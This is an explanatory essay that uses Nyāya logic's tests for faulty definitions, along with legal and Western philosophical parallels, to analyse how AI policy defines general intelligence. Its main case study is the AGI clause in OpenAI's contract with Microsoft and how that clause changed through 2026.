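# How definitions of general intelligence in AI policy include too much, too little or nothing

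## What makes a definition sound

A definition in a law or contract determines what the document applies to. Writing one is unusually hard in AI policy, because companies and governments write rules, deals and forecasts about kinds of AI that nobody can describe precisely and that, in some cases, nobody has built. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years its partner Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's newest technology once such a system existed, so a lot of money depended on whether the definition covered the right systems.

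A few technical terms recur in such definitions. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts using data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Compute and benchmark scores are easier to measure than intelligence, so people who write rules often use them as proxies for properties that are hard to measure, as the European Union does with its compute threshold for general-purpose AI models.

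A useful checklist for definitions comes from Nyāya, the Indian school of logic and theory of knowledge whose founding text, Gautama's *Nyāya-sūtra*, dates from about 100 CE. By its standards, a definition is faulty if it covers things it should not, misses things it should cover, or fits none of the things its author had in mind.

### Naming, defining, examining

The checklist is part of a three-step method that Vātsyāyana, the first commentator on the *Nyāya-sūtra* (about 400 CE), sets out in a passage translated in *Nyaya philosophy* (Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya 1967). Naming (*uddeśa*) means referring to a thing by its name. Defining (*lakṣaṇa*) means giving a characteristic that sets the thing apart from everything else. Examining (*parīkṣā*) means checking whether the characteristic suits the thing, using perception, inference and the other sources of knowledge that the Nyāya school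 accepts.

A characteristic sets a thing apart by serving as the ground of an inference: this animal differs from everything that is not a cow, because it has such-and-such a feature. A definition in this tradition is a tool for telling things apart, and it can go wrong in the ways an inference can. But a definition doesn't show how many kinds of a thing there are. Someone who has learned what perception, inference, comparison and testimony are could still wonder whether there is a fifth source of knowledge. Uddyotakara, a later commentator, explains that Gautama states the number separately to settle that doubt. Kuppuswami Sastri's *A Primer of Indian Logic* (1932) adds that definitions also fix how people use a word. For a term like "nameable", which covers everything, this is their only function, because there is nothing to tell the nameable apart from.

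By the seventeenth century the method was established in textbooks, the most successful of which was Annambhaṭṭa's *Tarkasaṃgraha*, or "manual of reason". Jha, in *Tarkasangraha*, a modern translation with notes, dates the manual to 1623 and finds naming and defining in it but no examining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy in Early Modern India* finds all three steps repeatedly. Both are probably right, because the objections and repairs are mostly in the *Dīpikā*, Annambhaṭṭa's commentary on his own manual. The *Dīpikā* also defines a definition as any characteristic that is co-extensive with the class, meaning that it belongs to all the members and to nothing else.

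### Three ways to misdefine a cow

Nyāya writers use the cow as a test case. The cow is the *lakṣya* (the target), and the feature proposed to pick it out is the *lakṣaṇa* (the defining mark).

If we define a cow as an animal with horns, the definition also covers buffaloes and deer. This fault is *ativyāpti*, over-inclusion. If we define a cow as a tawny animal, we leave out cows that are black or white, and the fault is *avyāpti*, under-inclusion. If we define a cow as an animal with a single, uncloven hoof, we leave out every cow, because all cows have cloven hooves. This fault is *asambhava*, impossibility. Hudli (2017), in *Visheshana and Lakshana*, a post to a mailing list on Indian philosophy, gives the formulas from the *Nyāyakośa*, a dictionary of the school's terms: an over-inclusive mark, or defining feature, is present in the target and also in something else; an under-inclusive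 mark is present in only part of the target; an impossible mark is absent from the target.

Suppose T is the target class and M is the set of everything that has the mark. The definition is sound when M and T are the same set. It is over-inclusive when M overlaps T but also contains things outside it, under-inclusive when M contains only part of T, and impossible when T has members but M contains none of them. A definition can be both over- and under-inclusive. "Tawny" has both faults, since many dogs are also tawny.

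*The lakṣaṇa of a lakṣaṇa* (2026) translates a Sanskrit commentary that links each fault in a definition to a way the inference fails. An over-inclusive mark leads to false conclusions, so anyone who reasons "this is no different from a cow, for it has horns" will be wrong about the buffalo. An under-inclusive mark gives no basis for the inference about some cows, and an impossible mark gives none for any cow. Impossibility therefore looks like the extreme case of under-inclusion, and a note that Jain Education International distributes makes this point with the example of a cow with two legs. That is logically sound, but it is still useful to separate the two faults because they call for different repairs. An author can often fix an under-inclusive definition by adding an alternative, as in "tawny or black or white", but needs to start again if the mark fits nothing in the target.

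The dewlap, the fold of loose skin that hangs from the throat, is the sound mark for defining a cow, because every cow has one and no other animal does.

Tradition treats having a dewlap as a sound mark of a cow. Hudli points out that the Sanskrit word covered only the cow's dewlap, whereas modern zoologists recognise dewlaps in many vertebrates, including dogs and rabbits. The example shows that a mark is sound relative to a population. "Has a dewlap" separates cows from the other animals in an ancient Indian farmyard, but an author who applies it to a zoo has to examine it again. Developers release new AI models every few weeks, so anyone who defines general intelligence has to re-examine the definition often.

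In Nyāya, a definition that passes all three tests can still fail by being circular. *The Nyaya View of Definition* (Chakrabarti, 2017) describes three kinds of circularity: a term appears in its own definition, two terms define each other, or a longer chain of definitions returns to its start. "AGI is AI with general intelligence" is circular in the first way. Chakrabarti also lists kinds of economy that help in choosing among definitions that pass. It is better to leave out whatever isn't needed to tell the thing apart, to use features directly related to the thing, and to use features that people can know first rather than ones they can only know later.

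### A repair at work

The examining step's value is easiest to see when a definition looks fine. Nyāya merged with a sister school, Vaiśeṣika, which sorts everything into categories. A pot is a substance, its blue colour is a quality, and its rolling across the floor is a motion. An obvious definition of substance is "what has qualities". This seems to separate substances neatly from the other categories, since pots have colours and weights but colours do not have colours.

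The problem comes from the school's own account of causation, in which a cause must exist before its effect and a substance is a cause of its own qualities. A new pot therefore has no colour, weight or other quality in the first moment of its existence. It is already a substance, but it lacks the mark. This is under-inclusion, since older pots do have the mark, but the exception is too brief for anyone to notice by looking at actual pots.

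Kuppuswami Sastri considers three ways to repair the definition. The first defines a substance as whatever has substancehood. This is true of the new pot but useless for inference, because "substancehood" adds nothing to the word "substance". The second defines it as whatever has qualities at some time or other, but this would exclude a pot that perished the instant it arose. The third, which the school adopts, uses universals, the recurrent properties, such as being a pot, that all members of a kind share. It defines a substance as a thing that has a universal, other than existence, which occurs together with a quality or a motion.

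The new pot has no colour yet, but it meets the definition because it has the universal substancehood, which occurs together with colour in every older pot. The clause "other than existence" keeps this repair for under-inclusion from making the definition over-inclusive. Existence is also a universal that occurs together with colour in pots, and in this system it belongs to qualities as well as to substances. Without the clause, the colour blue would count as a substance because it has existence.

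Nyāya philosophers held that a new pot has no qualities in its first moment, so defining a substance as something that has qualities leaves the pot out. People who draft AI rules often face the same problem. On its release day a model has no customers, revenue or record of harm, so a definition that depends on any of these misses the model just when a safety check would be cheapest. Drafters can also use the Nyāya remedy, which is to attach the duty to a kind of model known to acquire the property and then check carefully what else belongs to that kind.

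### Impossible, empty and undecidable

"Nothing meets that definition" is a common complaint about definitions of AGI. It can mean at least three things, only one of which is the Nyāya fault of impossibility.

A defining mark is impossible when nothing the definition is meant to cover has it, even if many other things do. Uncloven hooves, for example, are an impossible mark for cows, although horses have them.

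A definition is empty if nothing now in existence satisfies it, which is not necessarily a fault. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created otherwise than by fertilisation. Nobody has ever confirmed such a case, as Parliament hoped, but the definition would cover one if it arose. An empty definition can gain a member without any change in its wording, whereas a definition of cows as animals with a single hoof will exclude them however many are born. In a forecasting question such as "When will a system first do X?", the description is normally empty until the event happens. Emptiness becomes a fault when the author meant to cover things that already exist.

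A mark is undecidable when nobody can establish its presence in time to act on it. A rule might require a parole board to keep in prison every inmate who will commit another violent crime. This definition covers exactly the people the rule is for, and some inmates do meet it, but the board can't use it because it can't know who they are when it has to decide. In practice a board uses a proxy such as a risk score, which anyone can compute but which leads the board to hold some harmless people and release some dangerous ones. Much of AI policy consists of giving up accuracy in this way for a mark that somebody can check.

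The three Nyāya faults concern which things have the mark, so they do not cover undecidability, which concerns what people know. But the tradition can accommodate it. Vātsyāyana, in Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya's version, describes inference as knowledge that comes through a ground "rightly ascertained", and a mark that nobody can ascertain is no ground for inferring anything. Chakrabarti reports a preference for features that can be known early, which also suggests that people should be able to ascertain the mark.

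### The dewlap and the crow

The model definition of a cow in Nyāya philosophy mentions the dewlap, a flap of skin that has very little to do with what makes a cow a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conception of definition "diagnostic" rather than "essentialist", meaning that a definition gives a trait by which to identify the thing and makes no claim about its inner nature. Chakrabarti agrees that a definition need not state the essence, and adds that one thing can have several good definitions.

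Legislators can write a sound definition without waiting for a theory of intelligence. If a measurable feature, however uninteresting in itself, happens to belong to all the models a law is meant to cover and to no others, the law can use that feature to define them. But the definition works only as long as the feature continues to pick out those models, and nothing guarantees that it will.

Sanskrit authors have a stock example of what can go wrong when a thing is identified by a passing indicator, or *upalakṣaṇa*. A visitor asks which house is Devadatta's, and a neighbour answers that it is the one with the crow on it. This works if the visitor looks up at once, spots the house and from then on knows it by its door or its place in the street, even if the crow then flies off. But if the same answer were written on a card for next month's visitors, it would send them to the wrong house or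 to none.

Most policy definitions will be used well after they are written, when a marker that once identified the right systems may no longer do so. A given amount of training compute may single out the most capable models in one year and include mediocre ones a few years later, and as training methods improve, less compute can produce the same ability. A benchmark score can lose its meaning even faster, once developers start training models for the test. A definition can reasonably use such markers, provided somebody is responsible for checking periodically that they still identify the right systems.

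### Śrīharṣa's doubt

Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century sceptic from the Advaita Vedānta school, thought that no Nyāya definition could be sound, and wrote a long book criticising them. One of his targets was the definition of knowledge as true awareness. In his counterexample, a man closes his fist on some shells and asks how many he has, and someone correctly guesses five. The guesser's awareness is true, but few people would call it knowledge. When someone repairs the definition, Śrīharṣa looks for another counterexample.

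A more general worry behind the individual cases is that checking a definition is circular. To check whether all cows and only cows have a dewlap, I must already be able to tell which animals are cows. If I can, I don't need the definition, and if I can't, I have no way to check it. *Philosophy in Classical India* (Ganeri 2001) describes a broader sceptical charge, that reason can justify itself only through an infinite regress.

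The best-known Nyāya answer comes from Udayana in the eleventh century and, after Śrīharṣa, from Gaṅgeśa in the fourteenth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) translates the key passage, in which doubt is appropriate only as long as it does not contradict what the doubter does. A person who regularly lights a fire to get smoke cannot at the same time seriously doubt that fire causes smoke. Gaṅgeśa grants that repeated observation never rules out an exception. For example, iron scratches things made of earth, but it turned out not to scratch diamonds. He holds that knowledge does not require ruling out such exceptions, and that a well-supported regularity stands until someone produces an actual defeater.

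Gaṅgeśa is talking about inference, but his answer applies to definitions too, because a Nyāya definition is the ground of an inference. It also makes the circularity less of a problem. Herders sort cows from buffaloes without a definition. The examiner starts from that practice, finds a mark that agrees with it, and can then use the mark to classify animals the herders would be unsure about. Ganeri reads the later writers as defending something like an equilibrium, in which beliefs, actions, principles and theories support one another and none has to come first.

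The appeal to conduct seems to work for cows because people who argue about what a cow is still milk the same animals. It works less well for AGI because there is no comparable settled practice of sorting general intelligences from other things. Śrīharṣa's circularity objection is therefore stronger for AGI, and an author has to identify what is being defined in some other way.

### Chickens, fish and games

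Greek philosophers arrived at much the same tests. Book VI of Aristotle's *Topics* explains how to attack other people's definitions on five grounds. A definition may be under-inclusive, failing to be true of everything under the term (a definition of man has to be true of every man). It may put the thing in the wrong genus, or in none. It may be over-inclusive, applying to other things as well. It may pass all those tests and still fail to state the essence, which Nyāya does not require. Or it may state the essence badly, in obscure or superfluous words. Aristotle also says that definitions should start from what is prior and better known, which is close to Chakrabarti's economy in cognition.

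Diogenes Laertius, a biographer of the third century CE, tells a well-known story about a definition that included too much. Plato had defined man as a featherless biped, and was applauded for it. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a chicken, brought it to the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man." The words "with broad nails" were then added to the definition.

When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes plucked a chicken to refute him. The definition might have worked well in Athens for years if nobody had made a counterexample. Legal definitions face a similar problem because companies have motives to change what they build in response to the wording, though mostly to fall outside the definition. The Naiyāyikas did not face this problem when they defined cows, since cows do not change themselves to avoid a definition. A developer that can choose how much compute to use, or which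 tests to run, can sometimes choose which side of a definition its model falls on.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one made for a purpose. His example is "fish", which included whales in older usage. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves them out. The new concept is under-inclusive by the old usage, but Carnap did not count that as an error. He held that a replacement should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. He also held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory, but that it makes no sense to call one true or false. On this view, it is a weak objection to a contract's definition of AGI that people mean something else by the term, and a strong one that the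 definition does not do what the contract needs.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the possibility that the things a word covers have no single defining feature. Board games, card games, ball games and a child's throwing a ball at a wall are all games, he observed, yet no one feature is common to them all. Instead, they have overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. If "intelligence" works like "game", any single criterion for it will be under-inclusive, over-inclusive or both, and a longer search will not help. Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw a boundary for a special purpose, though they could already use the word without one. His family-resemblance argument therefore counts against anyone who claims to have discovered what general intelligence is, but much less against a legislator who stipulates a boundary and can say what it is for.

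### Measuring against a purpose

American constitutional lawyers developed the same kind of analysis for a practical reason. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws, yet nearly every law treats some people differently from others. In *The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949), Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek argued that a reasonable classification treats alike those who are similarly situated with respect to the purpose of the law. A statute singles out people with some trait in order to address some harm. The people with the trait and the people who cause the harm can be related in five ways, which correspond almost exactly to the Nyāya faults.

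| People with the trait, and people the law is aimed at | Nyāya verdict | Cow example |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups coincide | Sound | Has a dewlap |
| The groups have nobody in common | Impossibility | Has a single hoof |
| All trait-bearers are targets, but some targets lack the trait | Under-inclusion | Has a dewlap and a tawny coat |
| All targets have the trait, but so do others | Over-inclusion | Has horns |
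| The groups overlap in part | Over- and under-inclusion together | Has a tawny coat |

Tussman and tenBroek's example of over-inclusion is Herod, who ordered the killing of all the boys born at a certain time because one of them would cause his downfall. They also had in mind the then-recent wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Over-inclusion burdens people who have done nothing to bring it on, so it needs a strong justification. Legislators can more easily defend under-inclusion, on the ground that they may deal with a problem one part at a time.

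Lawyers add to the logicians' account a way to decide what a definition should cover. Everyone already knows which animals count as cows, but what a statute's definition should cover depends on the statute's purpose. The same words can therefore be sound for one purpose and faulty for another. "Animal with horns" is a bad definition of a cow but a reasonable one for a rule about which animals may travel loose in a truck.

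Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) argues that having rules at all means accepting some mismatch between a rule and its purpose. Suppose a restaurant puts up a sign, "No dogs allowed", so that nothing will annoy the diners. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a screaming toddler. "No annoying things allowed" would fit the purpose perfectly, but the doorman would have to argue with customers about what counts as annoying. A rule that gave way whenever it departed from its purpose would no longer be a rule, just the purpose restated. The restaurant accepts some bad results in exchange for a sign that anyone can apply.

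Showing that a definition includes too much shows that it imposes a burden, but judging how serious that is requires asking who bears the burden and what they get in return. A threshold that misses the one model the law was meant to cover is much worse than one that makes the developers of twelve harmless models file a form, even though it misclassifies fewer models. A definition that no system can meet would have no benefit to weigh against its burdens.

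Jonas Schuett applied these tests to AI law in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023). He says a legal definition should be neither over- nor under-inclusive relative to the regulatory goal, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. "Practicable" means that officials can tell without great effort whether a case falls under the definition, which rules out criteria that can't be decided. Flexibility rules out definitions that fit only current technology. Schuett concludes that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the most important of these requirements, and advises lawmakers not to base laws on the term. Instead, they should start from the risk they want to reduce and name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that produce it, such as facial recognition. This advice is sound, but it is hardest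 to follow when the risk comes from generality itself, because then there is no single application to name.

### The test

For a definition in AI policy the test comes to this.

1. Establish what the rule, contract or forecast is for, and from that the target class.
2. State the defining mark as the text has it, including who measures it and how.
3. Look for something outside the target class that has the mark. If there is one, the definition is over-inclusive.
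4. Look for a member of the target class that lacks the mark. If some members lack it, the definition is under-inclusive; if all of them do, it is impossible.
5. Ask separately whether anything now satisfies the definition, and whether anyone could establish that in time to act.

The weak point of this test is that it depends on the rule's purpose, which people who disagree about AI policy often dispute. A critic can make a definition look faulty by choosing a convenient purpose, so a fair critic runs the test once for each plausible one. The rule "No vehicles in the park", a favourite example in the philosophy of law, over-includes bicycles if its purpose is quiet, but perhaps not if its purpose is the safety of toddlers. In 1958 Lon Fuller asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is silent and won't run anyone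 over, so the rule over-includes it under either purpose. A fault that appears under every plausible purpose is a fault in the definition, while one that appears under only one mostly shows what the parties disagree about.

A definition can be partly tested even when its target class has no members yet. It is over-inclusive today if an existing system has the mark but plainly falls outside the definition's purpose. The mark is undecidable today if no one can say what measurement would show whether a system has it, or if that measurement would take years. Under-inclusion and impossibility are harder to establish. When the class is empty, "every member has the mark" and "no member has the mark" are both true because there are no counterexamples. The examiner therefore has to work from a description of the members people expect, and the verdict can be no more certain than that description.

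A definition that misses a later case can still be worth having. In 1990 the British Parliament passed a law on embryo research that defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Cloned human embryos did not exist then, but the cloning of Dolly the sheep six years later showed how someone might make one without fertilisation. Anyone could then have spotted the gap in the definition just by reading how Dolly was made. In November 2001 a judge held that the law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a cloning act within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords considered the purpose of the 1990 law and decided that it had covered cloned embryos all along.

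## OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Like the British embryo law, OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft had to deal with something nobody had made yet. Microsoft was investing $1 billion in a laboratory that existed to build AGI, and the two companies agreed that Microsoft would not get AGI if the laboratory succeeded. OpenAI (2019) announced in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

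AGI remained a term of the deal for almost seven years. In that time, the companies reportedly tied it to a sum of money, then gave a panel of experts a role in deciding whether it had been reached. In April 2026, they stopped making payments depend on it.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reproduces the definition in the companies' 2019 contract, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter. Outsiders could only guess whether the contract used the charter's definition until 2026, when the 36-page agreement became public as a trial exhibit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

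OpenAI's own board decided when a system met the definition. OpenAI wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*.

*AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains the exclusion as a way to prevent "commercial exploitation or abuse of emergent AI capabilities". On that account, the definition should cover systems so powerful that no company should own them for profit, which fits a laboratory whose nonprofit board sat above its investors. Microsoft, however, wanted a good return before its rights ran out. For that purpose, the definition should identify the point at which investors have received what the deal promised them. Much of the clause's later trouble came from using one word for both purposes when they call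 for different definitions.

### Which humans, which work

A statistician trying to measure whether a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" would first have to make several choices that the phrase leaves open.

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans AGI must outperform. An AI translator may beat the average bilingual adult and lose to a professional court interpreter. Workers also increasingly use AI tools, so the human standard rises as AI improves. In the same 2019 announcement, OpenAI partly settled the question by describing AGI as a system that would master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person. That is a far higher bar than the charter's, and it leaves out economic value and autonomy. OpenAI was therefore describing AGI in two quite different ways when it sold Microsoft rights that stopped at AGI.

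The phrase "economically valuable work" is also unclear. Nursing, roofing and cooking are economically valuable on any ordinary reading, and a system without a body can't do them. Raising one's own children is valuable too, but it is unpaid. It is also unclear how cost affects whether a system outperforms humans. A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs $5,000 an hour to run outperforms the lawyer in a sense, though few firms would use it. "Highly autonomous" may or may not include a coding program that works alone for a day and then needs an engineer to check the result.

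The contract changes the charter's "systems" to "a system". Under the plural wording, a thousand specialised programs might qualify together, while under the singular, one system has to meet the whole definition by itself. The parties probably didn't argue over the change, but a court might have had to decide what it meant.

The biggest problem with the definition is the word "most", which could refer to a share of workers or a share of wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 40 do office work for $100,000 a year and 60 do manual work for $30,000. An AI system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers would outperform humans at most work if work is measured by wages (69%), but not if it is measured by number of workers (40%).

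| How to count | Office work | Manual work | Share at which the AI is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| By jobs | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| By wages | $4.0 million | $1.8 million | 69% |
| By market value, after office work becomes 90% cheaper | $0.4 million | $1.8 million | 18% |

This system is AGI if we count work by wages, but not if we count it by jobs. If it is cheap to run, it may not stay AGI for long, because the price of office work falls once firms can buy it from a machine. If the price drops by 90% and firms buy the same amount, office work is worth $0.4 million, and the system outperforms people at only 18% of economically valuable work, even though it hasn't got any worse. If firms instead respond to the low price by buying twenty times as much office work, they spend $8 million on it, and the AI's share rises to 82%.

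The work that counts as economically valuable changes over time. In 1800 most American workers were on farms. A fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters would outperform people at most of the economically valuable work of that time, but nobody would call the fleet a general intelligence. The published wording doesn't specify a date or a method for measuring work. A drafter could keep its meaning from changing by adding both, as in "most of the work that people were paid for in 2019, weighted by wages".

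If the clause was meant to keep dangerous power out of commercial hands, it has a serious gap, because it leaves out systems that are superb at only a few things. A model could outperform every AI researcher and weapons designer but be useless for anything else. Even a generous count puts those workers at a few million, out of more than three billion worldwide, so the model would fall far short of "most" work and Microsoft would have kept its licence. Conversely, a system that did clerical and warehouse jobs slightly better than people might cover more than half of all jobs without being especially dangerous. Drafters who worry about power would do better to name the abilities they worry about, as OpenAI does with the capability thresholds in its safety policy.

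### A hundred billion dollars

The companies agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. The technology publication The Information revealed it in December 2024, in a report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

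The figure came from the way OpenAI raised money. In 2019 it set up a company that capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In an email that GeekWire found among the court documents, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Microsoft has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. A threshold based on what investors are owed depends on the terms they negotiated and doesn't measure what an AI system can do.

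By itself, the profit test includes things that nobody would call AGI. Suppose OpenAI sold only a translation app. With 500 million subscribers paying $10 a month, it would take in $60 billion a year. If a third of that was profit, its profits would total $100 billion after five years. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone.

The test also leaves out systems that most people would call AGI. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do nearly any job. If customers pay $130 billion a year for it and OpenAI spends $90 billion a year running it, the annual profit is $40 billion, and the system reaches the $100 billion threshold in two and a half years. But if two rivals release equally good systems and prices fall by 30%, OpenAI's revenue drops to $91 billion and its profit to $1 billion. At that rate, the same system would take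 a century to qualify. If OpenAI gave the system away, or kept it in-house to do research, it would never earn the $100 billion.

The reported wording excludes the translation app. "Only when" introduces a necessary condition, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* likewise describes the profits as an addition to the charter-style phrase. If a system had to pass both tests, the app would fail because it can't outperform people at most work, but the brilliant system with two rivals would fail too. Adding a condition to a definition can only narrow it. Microsoft stood to lose its rights when a system met this definition, so the extra condition worked in its favour.

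The profit test has the advantage that an accountant can check it. Two companies that might never agree on whether a machine is intelligent can agree on what it has earned, and profits of $100 billion are hard to fake. The test is also close to sound for Microsoft's purpose, because once the investors had received their maximum return, they would have had little reason to complain about losing the licence.

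But that argument is about profits OpenAI has already made, and the reported test was about systems with the *ability* to make them. An unreleased model might have that ability. To find out, somebody would have to forecast its customers, prices, costs and rivals for years ahead, and OpenAI and Microsoft would each make their own forecast. Such forecasts can't be audited the way past profits can. But a test based only on past profits would miss capable systems that don't make money, which a test of ability might catch.

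Even journalists who covered the test interpreted it differently. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumes the test refers to annual profits, whereas The Information had reported a total. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* describes a system that can generate "up to $100 billion in profits". Read literally, that wording includes a system that earns nothing.

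Under the auditable definition, the clause would have had no effect for years. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected no annual profit until 2029, and Windows Central reports that it could lose $44 billion before then. If OpenAI had made a profit of $25 billion a year from 2029, its profits would have totaled $100 billion at the end of 2032, regardless of what it had built by then.

Thurrott calls the test "patently ludicrous" because he thinks AGI is a technical term that people can prove or disprove in use, but the charter phrase has too many readings to justify that confidence. A better objection is that the AGI label makes a repayment schedule look like a safeguard for humanity. If the companies wanted Microsoft's rights to end at $100 billion, they could have written that without mentioning AGI.

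### Who declares and who gains

Until October 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself whether it had achieved AGI. GeekWire reports that, under those terms, a declaration of AGI by its board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. A precise definition limits the harm an interested party can do, because others can see when it gets the answer wrong. Under the charter phrase, OpenAI could honestly have counted by wages and found AGI, while Microsoft honestly counted by jobs and found none.

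This also weakened Microsoft's remedy. By 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft*, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but the case might have taken a long time, and bad faith is hard to prove against a party that has chosen one of several reasonable readings. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that the power to declare AGI, even unused, gave OpenAI leverage in renegotiating the contract.

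Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit arm into a more conventional company and, according to GeekWire, needed Microsoft's approval. GeekWire also reported that an investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. The two companies reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

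Under the same agreement, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so the clause no longer kept AGI from Microsoft. A verified declaration would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would lapse in 2030 anyway), and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts that share at roughly 20%. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025, so at that level of revenue, each year of delay in declaring AGI would have cost it around $4 billion.

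The high stakes justified an outside check on OpenAI, but the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could stop a premature declaration, but it could not find that OpenAI had built AGI without announcing it. This limit probably didn't bother Microsoft, since OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI. It should have concerned anyone who thought the clause was there to protect the public, because a company might well keep quiet about a system that would alarm regulators.

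The panel could not make the phrase clearer either. When the buyer and seller of a business disagree about its accounts, contracts often send the dispute to an independent accountant, who can settle it by applying accounting standards. Transformer notes that nobody outside knew which definition the panel would use, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that the companies had named no members and no criteria. The panel would have had to decide whether to count work by jobs or by wages, and whether to compare AI with average workers or with experts. It would therefore have written the definition after the parties had signed the contract. Courts can apply vague words like "reasonable" because they have long lines of earlier cases to compare, but this panel might have met only once, with no earlier cases to compare.

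Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recalls that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the deal, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft had been dismissive of companies that award themselves an AGI milestone. Both may have been right, but it is odd that they still let billions of dollars depend on the term.

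### Dropping the clause

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, it and Microsoft published the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) to reassure people that their deal still stood. They said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it, remained the same, but they didn't say what the definition was.

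Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would go on paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a fixed total, and that these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Willison and The Verge both took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. They are almost certainly right, because the amendment set a date or a fixed outcome for the main things that a finding of AGI used to decide.

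Under the new terms, payments stop when they reach a certain sum or at the end of 2030. An accountant can check either event, as with the profit test, but nobody has to call it AGI.

OpenAI was giving the term less weight elsewhere too. The day before the amendment, Altman published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI than the 2018 charter. AGI came up constantly at the Musk trial that spring, but nobody had to define it. Rocket Drew reported for The Information that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury "this isn't a technical case". By June, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026), Microsoft had set out to prove that it could work without OpenAI to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most mental tasks.

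If the clause was meant to keep overwhelming power out of commercial hands, the charter phrase includes both too much and too little, and the profit test, taken alone, is worse on both counts. If the clause was meant to see investors repaid, the profit test is nearly sound and the charter phrase is mostly irrelevant. A system that did almost all human work better and more cheaply than people would meet the charter phrase and could well earn the money, so neither standard is impossible to meet. No system met either one when the companies adopted them, as the companies intended. Whether any system now meets the charter phrase is undecidable, because the answer depends on choices that the published wording leaves open and that OpenAI's talk in 2026 of an "AGI era" doesn't settle. The profit test would be decidable if it counted money already earned, but as reported, it didn't.

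## Definitions that compare AI with a human adult

OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by work and then by money. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, with 32 co-authors, instead compare machines with people's mental abilities. Mark Gubrud, the first person to write of "artificial general intelligence", also made this comparison. His 1997 article on military technology used the term for systems that could replace a human mind wherever an operation needed one.

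Comparing AI with humans makes a definition easier to test. Nobody can reliably tell which systems are artificial general intelligences, but people are generally intelligent if anything is, so we can check whether they meet the definition's criterion. If most people don't, the criterion is probably wrong.

### Levels of AGI

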